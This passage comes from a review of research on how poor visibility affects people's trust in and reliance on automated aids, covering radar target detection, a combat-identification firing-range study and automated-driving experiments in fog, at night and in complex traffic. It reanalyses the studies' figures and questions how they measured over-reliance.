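Students rated their trust in each piece of advice from 1 to 5, averaging 3.07 when the aid was 75% confident, 2.57 at 50% and 2.49 at 25%. They seem to have taken low confidence as a sign that the aid performed poorly. They also trusted the aid more when it was described as an "expert" (2.92 on average) than as a "novice" (2.50).

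Heavy noise lowered trust slightly, from 2.78 to 2.63, but by Spain's measure students complied with the aid more in the noisier images. Compliance means acting on an aid's signal that something is there, and Spain measured it as the percentage of images in which students reported a target. The table shows these percentages. The figures for the "novice" aid with heavy noise were calculated backwards from Spain's overall averages, so they could be out by a few points.

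| Aid's stated confidence | "Expert" aid, moderate noise | "Expert" aid, heavy noise | "Novice" aid, moderate noise | "Novice" aid, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73% | 82% | 68% | about 77% |
| 50% | 51% | 64% | 48% | about 53% |
| 25% | 37% | 41% | 30% | about 36% |

Spain found that heavy noise changed how students responded to the "expert" aid's confidence. They reported more targets when the aid was 75% or 50% confident, but not significantly more when it was 25% confident. Spain suggests that the students used the aid's reputation to make up for what they couldn't see.

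But part of the increase has nothing to do with the aid. Students with the aid gave more false alarms in heavy noise, reporting a target in 55% of the images that had none, compared with 42% in moderate noise. When Spain included the students who never had an aid, the rate rose from 40% to 54%, so the unaided students must have shown a similar increase. People seem to report more targets when they can't see well, with or without an aid.

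A better test of whether students used the confidence figure is how much their answers changed with it. With the "expert" aid and moderate noise, they reported targets 36 percentage points more often at 75% confidence than at 25%. In heavy noise, the difference was 41 points.

Poor images seem to have made students rely more on the confidence figure, and its influence probably grew by more than those five points. In moderate noise, students could sometimes see the targets themselves, and targets were more common when the aid was more confident, so perhaps a quarter of the 36-point difference came from their own eyesight. In heavy noise they could barely tell the images apart, so almost all of the difference must have come from the aid.

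### Why more reliance would have helped with the radar images

Students started with 100 points and finished with an average of 127 in moderate noise and 109 in heavy noise. If the score reset to 100 between the two sets of images, as these averages suggest, students correctly judged 64% of the images with moderate noise and 55% of those with heavy noise.

Students could have done better in heavy noise without looking at the images. Answering yes when the aid gave 75% confidence and no when it gave 25% would have been right three times out of four. Guessing on the rest would have been right half the time, making 62.5% overall. The students scored well below this in heavy noise, so they were relying on the aid too little.

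Spain reached a different conclusion by treating compliance as optimal when it matched the aid's confidence. By this standard, someone should report a target in 75% of the images where the aid is 75% confident. In heavy noise, students with the "expert" aid reported a target in 82% of such images, which Spain describes as over-compliance.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't see the target. Since 75% of these images contain a target, a person who reports one at random in 75% of them will be right 62.5% of the time, while a person who always reports one will be right 75% of the time. The students reported targets in 82% of the images and were right about 66% of the time, so their supposed over-compliance made them slightly more accurate than matching would have.

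At 25% confidence, students did report too many targets. With the "expert" aid and heavy noise, they reported a target in 41% of images, even though the best answer for someone who couldn't see was always no. Spain counts this as over-compliance too, but the students were going against the aid's best guess, so it makes more sense to say they ignored the confidence figure. The wording may have encouraged them, since even at 25% the aid displayed a message that a target could be present. Spain suggests instead showing 75% confidence that there is no target, but notes that people often struggle with negative phrasing.

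Spain also describes false alarms as a drawback of showing the aid's confidence, but students with the aid gave fewer of them at 75% confidence than at 25%. The false alarm rate rose from 36% to 63% of the images without a target, while the share of images without a target fell from three quarters to one quarter. That makes about 27 false alarms per 100 images at 25% confidence and 16 at 75%.

Spain measured sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish images with a target from images without one, regardless of how readily they say yes. It averaged 0.29 for students with the aid and 0.31 for those without, where zero would mean that they couldn't tell the images apart at all. These similar averages don't show that the aid was useless, because Spain calculated sensitivity separately for each confidence level, and at any one level the aid showed the same message whether or not there was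 a target. Someone who followed the aid perfectly would therefore have gained points without becoming more sensitive.

Students' use of the aid also changed over time. In moderate noise, when the aid was 75% confident, they reported a target in about 75% of the images during the first two-thirds of the session but in only 63% during the last third. Spain found this kind of change only in the clearer images, and suggests that students could more easily see when the aid was wrong in those images.

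This would fit the idea that people keep trusting an aid in poor visibility because they can't see its mistakes. But students learned whether they were right after every image, so they could discover the aid's mistakes in heavy noise too. If Spain's explanation is correct, seeing a mistake must reduce people's trust in the aid more than learning about it afterwards.

### Live fire through darkened goggles

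A soldier who mistakes a friend for an enemy may kill someone. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, studied this danger with 12 military police soldiers on a US Army firing range in Maryland. The soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each round of shooting included ten targets in enemy camouflage and five in US Army camouflage, and each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless a soldier hit it first.

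The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. The darkest pair dimmed the light to close to dusk level. Kogler told the soldiers to shoot all enemy targets on sight and as few friendly and non-combatant targets as possible.

The aid imitated a device that sends a signal to a target and waits for a reply from a transponder, a small radio that friendly soldiers carry. The soldier aimed at the target, pressed a switch on the rifle, and heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. Each soldier fired without the aid, with a version that identified all five friendly targets, which Kogler calls 100% reliable, and with a version that identified only three of them, which Kogler calls 60% reliable. Before each round, Kogler told the soldiers which version they had.

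The 60% figure understates how well the weaker version performed. Both versions correctly answered "unknown" for every enemy, so neither called an enemy a friend. In all, the weaker one gave the right response for 13 of the 15 targets, or 87%.

Adding up Kogler's results for the 12 soldiers gives the number of friendly targets they fired on, out of 60 in each condition:

| Light through the goggles | No aid | Aid that identified 60% of friends | Aid that identified 100% of friends |
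|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 (33%) | 9 (15%) | 0 |
| 10% | 22 (37%) | 12 (20%) | 0 |
| 2% | 41 (68%) | 17 (28%) | 0 |

Darkness and the aid both had significant effects, and so did their interaction (p = 0.024). Darkness increased the number of friends shot the most when soldiers had no aid. Part of this interaction is unavoidable, because darkness can't raise that number if an aid keeps it at zero. With the weaker aid, the increase from 9 to 17 was not significant in Kogler's comparisons between individual conditions.

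The aid did not make soldiers miss more enemies. They failed to engage about one enemy in ten, with no significant difference between the aids or the light levels. Although checking a target took an average of 1.9 seconds, soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy about as quickly with the aid (3.3 seconds) as without it (3.4 seconds). Kogler suggests that they made up the time by deciding faster once they had heard the aid's answer.

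Soldiers reported relying more on the aid when they could see less. After each round, they estimated how much they had based their decisions on their own vision and how much on the aid. Vision accounted for an average of 53% with the brightest goggles, 38% with the middle pair and 18% with the darkest, and these differences were significant.

The soldiers did not rely significantly less on the weaker aid than on the perfect one. Vision accounted for 41% of their decisions with the weaker aid and 31% with the perfect one. They may not have adjusted enough for the friends that the weaker aid would miss, although 12 people are too few to rule out a larger adjustment.

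### Whether the soldiers relied on the weaker aid too much

Kogler concludes that relying on the less reliable aid in the dark led soldiers to shoot friendly targets. When the aid's result for a friendly target was "unknown", soldiers who could not see well assumed it was an enemy and fired. Kogler says this fits earlier research on misuse, and warns that an unreliable aid might even increase friendly fire.

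Nearly all the friends fired on by soldiers using the weaker aid were probably ones it had failed to identify. The aid answered "unknown" for two of the five friendly targets in each round, or 24 across the 12 soldiers at each light level. No individual soldier using it fired on more than two friends in a round, and nobody fired on any friend when an aid identified all five.

If so, soldiers fired on 38% of the friends the aid missed in the brightest goggles, 50% in the middle pair and 71% in the darkest. Without an aid, they fired on 33%, 37% and 68% of all friends. Hearing "unknown" made almost no difference in the darkest goggles, where soldiers would probably have fired on most of the missed friends even without the aid.

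The 13-point gap with the middle goggles could be a sign of over-reliance, because soldiers could still see fairly well through them. But the gap is only about three targets out of 24, so it could also be chance. At every light level, soldiers shot far fewer friends with the weaker aid than with no aid, even though it missed two friends in five. Such an aid might still cause more friendly fire under other conditions.

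### The unequal costs of the aid's errors

An identification aid of this kind can recognise only friends. A target marked "unknown" may be an enemy, but it may also be a civilian, an ally without a transponder or a friendly soldier whose transponder has a flat battery. A soldier who treats "unknown" as "enemy" may kill one of these people.

Holding fire on an enemy is dangerous too, but the soldier may get another chance to identify the target or take cover. An aid that wrongly identified an enemy as a "friend" could lead the soldier to ignore someone about to shoot. Kogler's aid never made that mistake, so soldiers could safely trust every "friend" response and had reason to doubt only "unknown" responses. They could not learn this from an overall reliability figure.

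How much soldiers should doubt "unknown" depends on how bad each mistake would be. With the weaker aid, ten of the twelve targets that produced this answer were enemies, so the odds that a target was an enemy were five to one. A soldier who could see nothing should have fired only if shooting a friend was less than five times as bad as letting an enemy go. Without the aid, the odds were only two to one. Hearing "unknown" should therefore have made a soldier more willing to fire than having no information at all, but it didn't necessarily justify firing.

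The odds also depend on how many friends and enemies are nearby. Suppose there are 100 friendly soldiers and ten enemies, and the aid again identifies 60% of the friends. It will show "unknown" for 40 friends and ten enemies, so the odds are four to one that an unknown target is a friend. A soldier who had learned to shoot at "unknown" on Kogler's range, where enemies outnumbered friends, would usually be shooting at friends here, even though the aid was just as reliable.

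### When following the aid more improved accuracy

The soldiers relied more on the aid in the conditions where it helped most. With the brightest goggles, the weaker aid cut the number of friends they fired on by 11, from 20 to 9. With the darkest, it cut the number by 24, from 41 to 17. The soldiers estimated their own reliance, and people don't always know what influenced them. But without the aid they fired on two-thirds of the friends in the dark, so they could hardly have avoided so many mistakes using only their eyes.

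When the radar images were very noisy, students' answers followed the aid's confidence more closely, which probably made them somewhat more accurate than they would otherwise have been. Their accuracy still fell from 64% to 55%, because the extra help did not make up for what they could no longer see. Similarly, the lower accuracy in hazy video does not show that handing over decisions was a mistake, since accuracy might have fallen further without the analyst.

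Trust is a poor predictor of how much people rely on an aid. Students trusted the radar aid slightly less in heavy noise but relied on it more. In the video experiment, trust did not predict who would hand over a decision. Kogler did not measure trust, but the soldiers may have relied on the aid more in the dark because they lost confidence in their eyesight, not because they trusted the aid more.

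These results depend on how well the aid works in poor visibility. A transponder sends its reply by radio, so dark goggles don't affect it. Spain's aid worked equally well in both kinds of image, but only because Spain set the proportion of targets at each confidence level in advance. Software that had to find the targets in the noisy images would probably have become less accurate too.

Suppose heavy noise had weakened Spain's aid so that targets were present in only 60% of the images where it showed 75% confidence, and in 40% of those where it showed 25%. Someone who followed the aid without looking at the images would then be right 55% of the time overall instead of 62.5%. The aid would still show 75%, so the user couldn't tell from its message that it had become less accurate.

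## Automated driving in fog and at night

Drivers can rely on an automated car simply by looking away from the road. Researchers at the University of Michigan expected fog to make drivers rely on the automation more. In their simulator, fog did not significantly change how much drivers trusted the car, but it weakened the usual tendency of drivers who trust the car more to watch the road less. In an experiment at Old Dominion University, drivers trusted an automated car about as much at night as by day.

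These results are evidence against the idea that people become complacent whenever they can't see well. But the Michigan fog was fairly thin, the Old Dominion drivers did not rate the night as harder than the day, and the automation worked equally well whatever the visibility. The experiments also provide more evidence about trust than about whether drivers relied on the car too much.

### Fog, false alarms and a letter search

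Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguished internal risk, which comes from uncertainty about the automation, such as a warning system that is often wrong, from external risk, which comes from uncertainty about the driving situation, such as fog. They expected internal risk to lower trust. They argued that external risk would probably raise both trust and reliance, because feeling vulnerable can prompt people to trust.

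Thirty-six drivers, with an average age of about 23, took part in four simulated drives of roughly ten minutes each. The car kept its lane and speed by itself but could not steer around a stopped vehicle. About eight seconds before the car reached one, a recorded voice announced the vehicle and said either that the driver should take control or that no action was needed. If a driver failed to avoid a vehicle in the same lane, the automation made an emergency stop.

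Drivers also had to find a letter Q among many Os on a touchscreen to their right. They gained one point for each Q and lost 25 for each collision or emergency stop, and the best scorers won money. Since they couldn't search the screen and watch the road at the same time, they had to decide how much to rely on the car to drive.

The warnings were always correct on two of the drives. On the other two, three of the ten warnings were false alarms, which were placed early in the drive because early errors tend to affect trust most. One drive of each kind took place in fog, and every driver completed all four drives, in an order that varied between drivers.

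In clear weather, drivers could see a stopped vehicle more than 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away, or 14 seconds before reaching it. Fog halved the distance and the time. It did not affect the automation, which gave its warning just before the vehicle came into view. The experiment could therefore test the effect of poor visibility separately from that of poor reliability, as Kogler had done with darkened goggles on the firing range.

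In preliminary ratings from 27 of the drivers, false alarms lowered trust and fog made little difference to it. Petersen and colleagues reported no significance tests for these ratings and left the effect on reliance for a later analysis.

### Trust stayed much the same but mattered less

*How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behaviour* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reported fuller results for 37 drivers. This is probably the same experiment as in the earlier paper, because the design was the same and four of the researchers worked on both.

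Unreliable automation lowered trust, but fog had no significant effect on it. With 37 drivers, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it would usually have detected an average change in trust of about half the standard deviation of individual drivers' changes. Fog is therefore unlikely to have raised trust by much.

Daronnat's players, by contrast, trusted their aid more under every obstruction, but perhaps only because the obstructions came later in the experiment. The Michigan results give some support to this explanation. Drivers' trust increased over time when the automation was reliable, and fog had no clear effect when the order of the drives varied.

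Drivers who trusted the car more generally spent less time watching the road. In fog, this link was weaker. There are two quite different ways this could have happened, which are easier to see with some invented figures for the share of time that drivers spend watching the road:

| Conditions | Wary drivers | Trusting drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
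| Fog, if trusting drivers watch more | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Fog, if wary drivers watch less | 48% | 40% | 8 points |

In the second row, fog makes trusting drivers more careful, and in the third, it makes wary drivers check less. Both produce the weaker link that Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found, so we can't tell from that link alone whether drivers watched the road more or less in fog.

Trusting drivers might look up more in fog because it feels dangerous. Wary drivers, however, had less reason to look up than in clear weather, when they could spot a stopped vehicle about six seconds before the warning. In fog, the warning came first, so they could not spot one any sooner by checking the road.

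On either reading, the result does not fit well with the simple account that fog makes drivers trust the car more and so stop watching the road. Fog did not noticeably raise trust, and trust had less influence on watching the road. Fog might still increase reliance in some other way, such as by making a look at the road less informative.

### What gaze and a second task can measure

Researchers often measure how much drivers rely on automation by tracking their eye movements. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) describes two such measures. The monitoring ratio is the proportion of time a driver spends looking at the road, and monitoring frequency is how often the driver's gaze switches between the road and elsewhere. In that experiment, the monitoring ratio differed significantly between conditions meant to give drivers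 different levels of situation awareness, but monitoring frequency did not.

*Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019), a plan for further Michigan experiments, calls the monitoring ratio the most important measure of trusting behaviour in the team's simulator. That seems reasonable in ordinary conditions. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring. *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust* (2025), an experiment with 34 people, found that those with more trust looked at the displays inside the car for longer and more often.

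But both of these recent experiments compared driving modes, not weather, and the Michigan result suggests that gaze is a poor guide to trust in fog. If the link between gaze and trust weakens, two drivers who watch the road for the same amount of time may have very different levels of trust. Estimates of trust based on the clear-weather link would then be wrong.

The score on a second task is also an imperfect measure of reliance. Michigan drivers who trusted the car more did better at the letter search, especially when the automation was reliable. Visibility did not significantly change this link, although it did change the link between trust and watching the road. Gaze and task scores are therefore not interchangeable measures of reliance. A driver can glance at the road often and still find letters fast, while someone who stares at the touchscreen may score poorly because they are bad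 at the search.

### Whether looking away was a mistake

Some of the Michigan warnings were false, but the system never failed to warn of a stopped vehicle. Drivers had good reason to doubt a warning on the unreliable drives, but if they heard none, they could safely assume that no stopped vehicle was close, even in fog. A driver who ignored the road until hearing a spoken warning was relying heavily on the car, but risked little by doing so.

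The scoring system made looking away even more attractive. If a driver found one Q every three seconds while looking at the touchscreen, then watching the road for half of a ten-minute drive would forgo 100 points, equal to the penalty for four emergency stops. Watching the road would raise the score only if it prevented more than four stops that the driver could not have avoided by responding to the warnings.

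Seven or eight seconds is usually enough time for a driver to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers in which the average time was 2.72 seconds. But the averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so some drivers need much longer.

The drivers did not know that the system would never miss a vehicle, so it was sensible to keep checking. But the experiment gave them almost no opportunity to catch a dangerous error by watching the road. It can show whether fog changed how much they watched, but a low monitoring ratio would not be evidence of over-reliance. A test of over-reliance would need a system that misses some vehicles an attentive driver could see in time.

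Zhao and colleagues planned to include such misses, but with curvy roads instead of fog as the external risk. They predicted that errors would reduce trust less on curvy roads than on straight ones, because drivers would make allowances for the harder task. If drivers make the same allowances in the dark, they may keep trusting a car just after it has failed.

### Seven drives by day or by night

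In *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, Mishler (2019) used simulated daytime and nighttime driving to test whether people lose more trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy. People had done so in an earlier letter-search experiment, so Mishler expected a failure by day to damage trust more than the same failure at night.

In the experiment, 122 undergraduates each took seven drives in an automated car, either all by day or all at night. They had to keep their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals in case they needed to take over. After each drive, they answered a questionnaire about their trust in the car and rated how difficult the drive had been.

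The car handled the first three drives without error. At the end of the fourth, it came to a construction zone in its lane. For a third of the students, it steered safely around it. For another third, it beeped about six seconds before reaching the zone to signal that they should take over. For the rest, it gave no warning and kept going, so they would crash unless they noticed and steered or braked. The last three drives were free of errors.

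Trust rose over the first three drives, then fell in both groups that had to take over. Most of the recovery came on the next drive, and trust levelled off below its earlier peak. Students whose car made no error had more trust throughout the last four drives.

In Mishler's study, takeover requests reduced drivers' trust nearly as much as silent failures did, and the difference was not significant. This could be a problem in fog, where a well-designed car may have to hand back control when it detects that its sensors can't see well enough. Drivers might then trust it less even though it acted correctly. However, the car in the study beeped without giving a reason. Some earlier studies also found no loss of trust after takeover requests, but they measured trust only after several requests, by which time it may have recovered.

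Lighting had no significant effect on trust at any stage, so the students did not forgive the car more readily at night. But this is a weak test of Mishler's prediction, because the students did not find the night drives significantly harder. Each student drove only by day or only at night, and so could not compare the two. The headlights were on, and in both conditions the construction zone came into view about 480 feet (146 metres) ahead.

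The students seem to have judged difficulty by how well the car performed. Those who experienced the silent failure rated the fourth drive as harder than the other groups did. They also rated the last three drives as harder than the error-free group did, although those drives were identical for everyone.

Darkness may have made the silent failure more dangerous without affecting trust. Eleven of the 21 students who faced the failure by day crashed, compared with 15 of the 21 who faced it at night. This difference could easily be chance, since an experiment with groups this small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 40 percentage points or more.

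The takeover request had a much clearer effect. One of the 42 students who heard it crashed, compared with 26 of the 42 who got no warning. Among those who avoided a crash, students with a warning took an average of 3.20 seconds to react, and those without one took 4.05. The unwarned students were supposed to be watching the road, but Mishler did not track their eyes. Some may have looked away, and others may have seen the obstacle but waited too long, expecting the car to avoid it.

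### How reliance can change while trust stays the same

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, offer a model that helps explain how fog could change reliance without changing trust. It represents a driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload second by second. All three follow the same kind of equation, which for trust is:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *a* × *T*(*k*) + *b* × *d*(*k*) + *c*

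*T*(*k*) is the driver's trust at second *k*, and *d*(*k*) is the complexity of the road situation. The number *a* determines how much trust carries over to the next second, *b* is the effect of complexity, and *c* is a constant. In the model, each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload, and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold.

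Suppose fog raises drivers' perceived risk and workload but does not change their trust in the automation. A driver whose trust is already above the threshold will keep the automation on, however dangerous the fog seems. A second driver, who was using it only because the road seemed safe, will switch it off. A third, who had been steering by hand, may switch it on because driving has become too demanding. An experimenter who averaged the three would find no change in trust or reliance, although two of them had changed whether they used the automation.

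Jeevanandam and Jain say the model could include reduced visibility, but they tested it with construction zones. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city and could turn the automation on or off. In the model, trust, perceived risk or both explained the switching for most of them. Workload mattered for only one, perhaps because the participants had no second task.

In the model, people can also react at different speeds. If *a* is 0.98 for perceived risk, a driver's sense of danger moves halfway to its new level in about 34 seconds. If *a* is 0.998, this takes nearly six minutes, and the driver may be through a short bank of fog before feeling much less safe. Average ratings at the end of a drive would not show this delay. The simulator experiment in *How Can I Trust You?* could detect it, because drivers rated their trust eight times during each drive while they watched videos.

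### What the simulators leave out

Drivers in the Michigan simulator lost 25 points for a crash. On a real road, the danger might make drivers watch more closely, regardless of what they think of the automation. *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020) reports that people in a real car trusted the system less, and paid less attention to a second task, when road conditions were more challenging. But they still looked away from the road for longer when writing a text message than during any other task, even though they said they trusted the lane keeping less as the tasks became more complicated.

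Another road study, *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, found that driving conditions did not affect trust in the automation. Drivers were still cautious, overruling the automatic steering about three times a minute and keeping their feet on or above the pedals for 65.8% of the time while using adaptive cruise control. The conditions studied included bends, congestion and roundabouts, so the result may not apply to fog.

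Real fog can also be much thicker than the fog in the Michigan study, which left 150 metres of road visible. At the simulated car's speed of about 78 kilometres an hour, an alert driver could stop well within that distance. If fog cut the view to 50 metres, the driver would have only 2.3 seconds between seeing a stopped vehicle and hitting it, less than the average takeover time. Other simulator work suggests drivers stay in their lane about as well as usual until they can see less than 30 metres ahead. The Michigan drivers may therefore have had little reason to lose confidence in their own driving, and losing that confidence is one of the main ways fog could increase reliance on automation.

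At least one simulator experiment has used thicker fog, with 48 drivers taking back control in clear air, light fog and dense fog. But a request to take over is an instruction to stop relying on the car, so the drivers' responses show how ready they were to drive, not whether they would have chosen to keep the automation on.

The Michigan fog also had no effect on the car's sensors, whereas real fog may impair both the sensors and the driver's vision. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a more realistic simulation, in which the automation became less reliable in fog and snow. Some participants had a car that was 100% reliable and always drove in sunshine, while others had one that was 60% reliable and always drove in poor visibility. Comparing these two groups can't separate the effect of the weather from that of the errors. Only a third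 reliability level, 80%, occurred in both kinds of weather.

The Michigan results suggest that drivers will lose trust in such a car if they notice that it has become less reliable. Drivers in the study almost certainly noticed the false alarms, because the voice announced them. In real fog, a camera may miss a vehicle that the driver can't see either, so the driver's trust could stay the same.

People seem to react strongly to misses they notice. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li (2025) found that simulator users trusted an automated car less after misses than after false alarms. They also had better situation awareness in the trials with misses.

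A simulator session also cannot reproduce years of experience with one car. The Michigan drivers and Mishler's students each spent about 40 minutes with the automation. Li found that when automation was more reliable, people trusted it more but were less aware of the situation around them. A driver who has had many trouble-free drives in clear weather may therefore be paying little attention when fog arrives.

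A useful experiment would give people weeks of clear driving with one automated system and then introduce fog without warning. *From Raw Gaze to Meaningful Features* (2025) describes a simulator drive that could serve as the final session. An eye tracker recorded where people looked as they drove on a motorway for about ten minutes and then through sudden, dense fog for about two. They appear to have driven without automation, which would provide the manual baseline. An experimenter could repeat the drive with automation, make its sensors perform worse in the fog for half of the drivers, and include some hazards that the car fails to detect but an attentive driver could avoid.

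## Driver assistance among merging, braking and leading vehicles

Even in clear weather, drivers can't be sure what the vehicles around them will do next. Experiments suggest that close or complicated traffic makes drivers feel less safe and somewhat less willing to leave the driving to an automated aid. Their stated trust in the aid hardly changes in ordinary traffic, but it falls after a near miss. In fog, drivers also use the car ahead as a guide to the road, and they may stay close to it even though that leaves them little time to brake.

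### Steering against the aid on real roads

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla around Delft and Rotterdam with and without driver assistance. Adaptive cruise control managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, while lane centring helped steer it towards the middle of the lane. The route covered a quiet motorway, a busy one with several junctions, and a narrow, winding road with roundabouts. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter asked drivers how much they trusted the overall situation and, when the automation was on, how much they trusted it.

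Drivers trusted the situation slightly less on the busy motorway (82%) than on the quiet one (85%). They seem to have noticed the heavier traffic without trusting the aid any less.

Drivers often steered against the lane centring, but this may not indicate a lack of trust. They did so about as often on every road, and those who did it more did not report significantly less trust.

The design of the aid probably explains much of this. The Corolla's lane centring can't keep the car in its lane unless the driver also steers, and if it detects no steering, it starts to swerve and eventually switches off. The study counted a conflict whenever drivers steered differently from the aid. Drivers signalled that they felt at risk in only 2.9% of these conflicts.

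Drivers' foot position was no better a guide to their trust. They kept their feet away from the pedals more on the busy motorway, where they trusted the situation less. The busy motorway always came after the quiet one, so they may have wanted a more comfortable position by then.

After the drive, drivers said they were less comfortable using the assistance in unstable traffic and on roundabouts. The study calls this disuse, but the experimenters had told drivers when to use the assistance, so the ratings show what they might have preferred, not what they did.

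Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, let simulator drivers switch cruise control on and off as they liked. Drivers used it less of the time in more complex traffic. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), which analyses the same experiment, reports 29 drivers.

This is better evidence that complex traffic reduces reliance, but drivers may not have chosen all of the reduction. In the Corolla, braking turns cruise control off until the driver turns it back on. If the simulator worked the same way, drivers who had to brake more often would have used cruise control less, whatever they thought of it.

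Switching cruise control off in traffic may also be a mistake. On the quiet motorway in the Delft study, cruise control cut the number of times drivers came within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead from about 81 an hour to 11. On the busy motorway, the number fell from 66 to 42. Drivers signalled that they felt at risk in only 3.2% of these cases, so those who switch it off in heavy traffic may be losing protection from a danger they hardly notice.

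### A vehicle that cuts in and brakes

Unlike drivers on a real road, the 25 drivers in a simulator study by He et al. (2022) all faced the same dangerous events, while an automated car steered and controlled its own speed at about 100 kilometres an hour. A vehicle joined from a slip road, passed the automated car and cut in ahead of it. At that moment, the vehicle ahead of them braked to 60 kilometres an hour.

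The drivers could see the merging vehicle, but they couldn't tell how closely it would cut in or how hard it would have to brake. He et al. used all nine combinations of three gaps (5, 15 and 25 metres) and three braking rates (2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared), as well as hard braking without a merging vehicle. Each driver experienced all ten events twice, in random order, and rated the danger and their trust in the automation after each one.

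He et al. fitted a statistical model to the trust ratings, which were on a ten-point scale:

trust = 8.78 − 6.27/*T* − 0.125*B* + 0.016*Y* + 0.37*R*

Time to collision is how long the car would have taken to hit the vehicle ahead if neither had changed speed, and *T* is its shortest value in seconds. *B* is how hard the vehicle ahead braked, *Y* is the number of years the driver had held a licence, and *R* goes up by one when the driver meets the same event a second time.

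Because *T* is in the denominator, trust depends much more on very close encounters than on moderately close ones. Trust falls by 0.3 points when the shortest time to collision drops from 20 seconds to 10, and by another 2.5 when it drops from 10 seconds to 2. This may be why heavier traffic did not affect trust on the roads around Delft, where most of the driving was uneventful.

Perceived danger changed more than trust did. In a similar model, halving the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead raised the danger rating by about 1.7 points. Nearly half the drivers gave trust ratings of 7 or more after all events except the most critical ones, which combined the smallest gap with the hardest braking.

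Events that seemed more dangerous also reduced trust more. The correlation between average danger and average trust across the events was −0.92. Within individual drivers it was weaker, at −0.65, and statistically significant for only 13 of the 25.

Drivers' average trust in the automation rose from 6.84 before the drive to 7.92 afterwards, perhaps because the car had handled nearly everything. But they were no more willing to hand over control (6.60 before and 6.56 after), and they thought it more necessary to monitor the car (2.96 before and 4.56 after).

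Later studies suggest that unpredictability itself makes traffic feel dangerous. The doctoral thesis *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) includes an online survey in which more than 2,100 people rated the danger in motorway scenes. Distance from other vehicles and uncertainty about what they would do were particularly important predictors of the ratings. In *How do drivers perceive risks during automated driving scenarios*, Perello March et al. (2023) also found that drivers perceived moderate risk as traffic gradually became more complex, even when they were generally inclined to trust the automation.

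### What a driver's braking shows about trust

Drivers in the merging experiment could use the pedals but not the steering wheel. Seven of the 25 braked during at least one event, and these seven reported more danger and less trust than the others.

Braking is a useful sign of low trust because the driver is taking over a job the automation is already doing. Researchers can also record it without interrupting the driver to ask for a rating. In the Corolla, it is a clearer sign than a small steering correction, because the driver has to keep steering while the aid is on.

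But braking is more useful for distinguishing between drivers than for tracking one driver's trust from moment to moment. After He et al. controlled for how critical each event was, harder braking by the driver was significantly linked to higher perceived danger but not to lower trust (p = 0.070). Similarly, in the Delft road study, more trusting drivers tended to keep their feet away from the pedals for longer, but individual drivers' foot position did not change with their trust.

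Drivers gave each trust rating after the event, so a frightening merge could have caused both the braking and the low rating. The 18 drivers who never braked did not necessarily trust the car. Some may have thought it was already braking hard enough, and others may have been too slow to react.

The fact that He et al. programmed no failures does not make the drivers' braking under-reliance. The automation did not react to the merging vehicle until that vehicle's centre had crossed the lane marking, and in three of the events the gap between the cars shrank almost to zero. One driver thought there had been a collision. Unnecessary braking delays a driver by a few seconds on an empty road, so a driver who suspects that the automation has reacted too late has good reason to brake, unless another vehicle is close behind.

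### Why drivers stay close to the car ahead in fog

A driver who is unsure what the car ahead will do can drop back in clear weather, but doing so in dense fog makes the car disappear. Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012) studied this problem in *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?*, using a simulator with 27 participants. Participants could see the car ahead only within about 35 metres, in much thicker fog than in the Michigan experiment, where fog did not significantly change trust.

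Each participant drove in clear air and in fog, with and without automatic control of the distance to the car ahead, and always had to steer. For part of each drive, the car ahead travelled at a steady 80 kilometres an hour. When participants controlled their own speed, they followed it at an average of 59 metres in clear air but 26 metres in fog, which kept it just in sight.

The automation, by contrast, held the car at seven fixed distances for ten seconds each, so Saffarian and colleagues could measure how participants felt and steered at distances they would not have chosen. The table shows four of the seven distances. Participants rated their feeling of risk from 0% to 100%. Steering activity is the average speed at which they turned the wheel, in degrees per second.

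| Distance to the car ahead | Felt risk, clear | Felt risk, fog | Steering activity, clear | Steering activity, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres | 69% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 26 metres | 20% | 28% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 81 metres | 8% | 38% | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| 161 metres | 5% | 38% | 0.79 | 1.49 |

In clear air, participants felt safer the further back they were. In fog, they felt safest when the car ahead was near the limit of visibility and less safe once it had disappeared. The increase from 28% to 38% is only borderline significant, but the evidence for the extra steering is stronger. Participants had to make more corrections without the car ahead to show where the road went.

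Participants reported more risk overall with automatic control of the distance, mainly because it took them to uncomfortable distances. At similar distances, the risk they felt did not differ significantly between automatic and manual control, in fog or in clear air.

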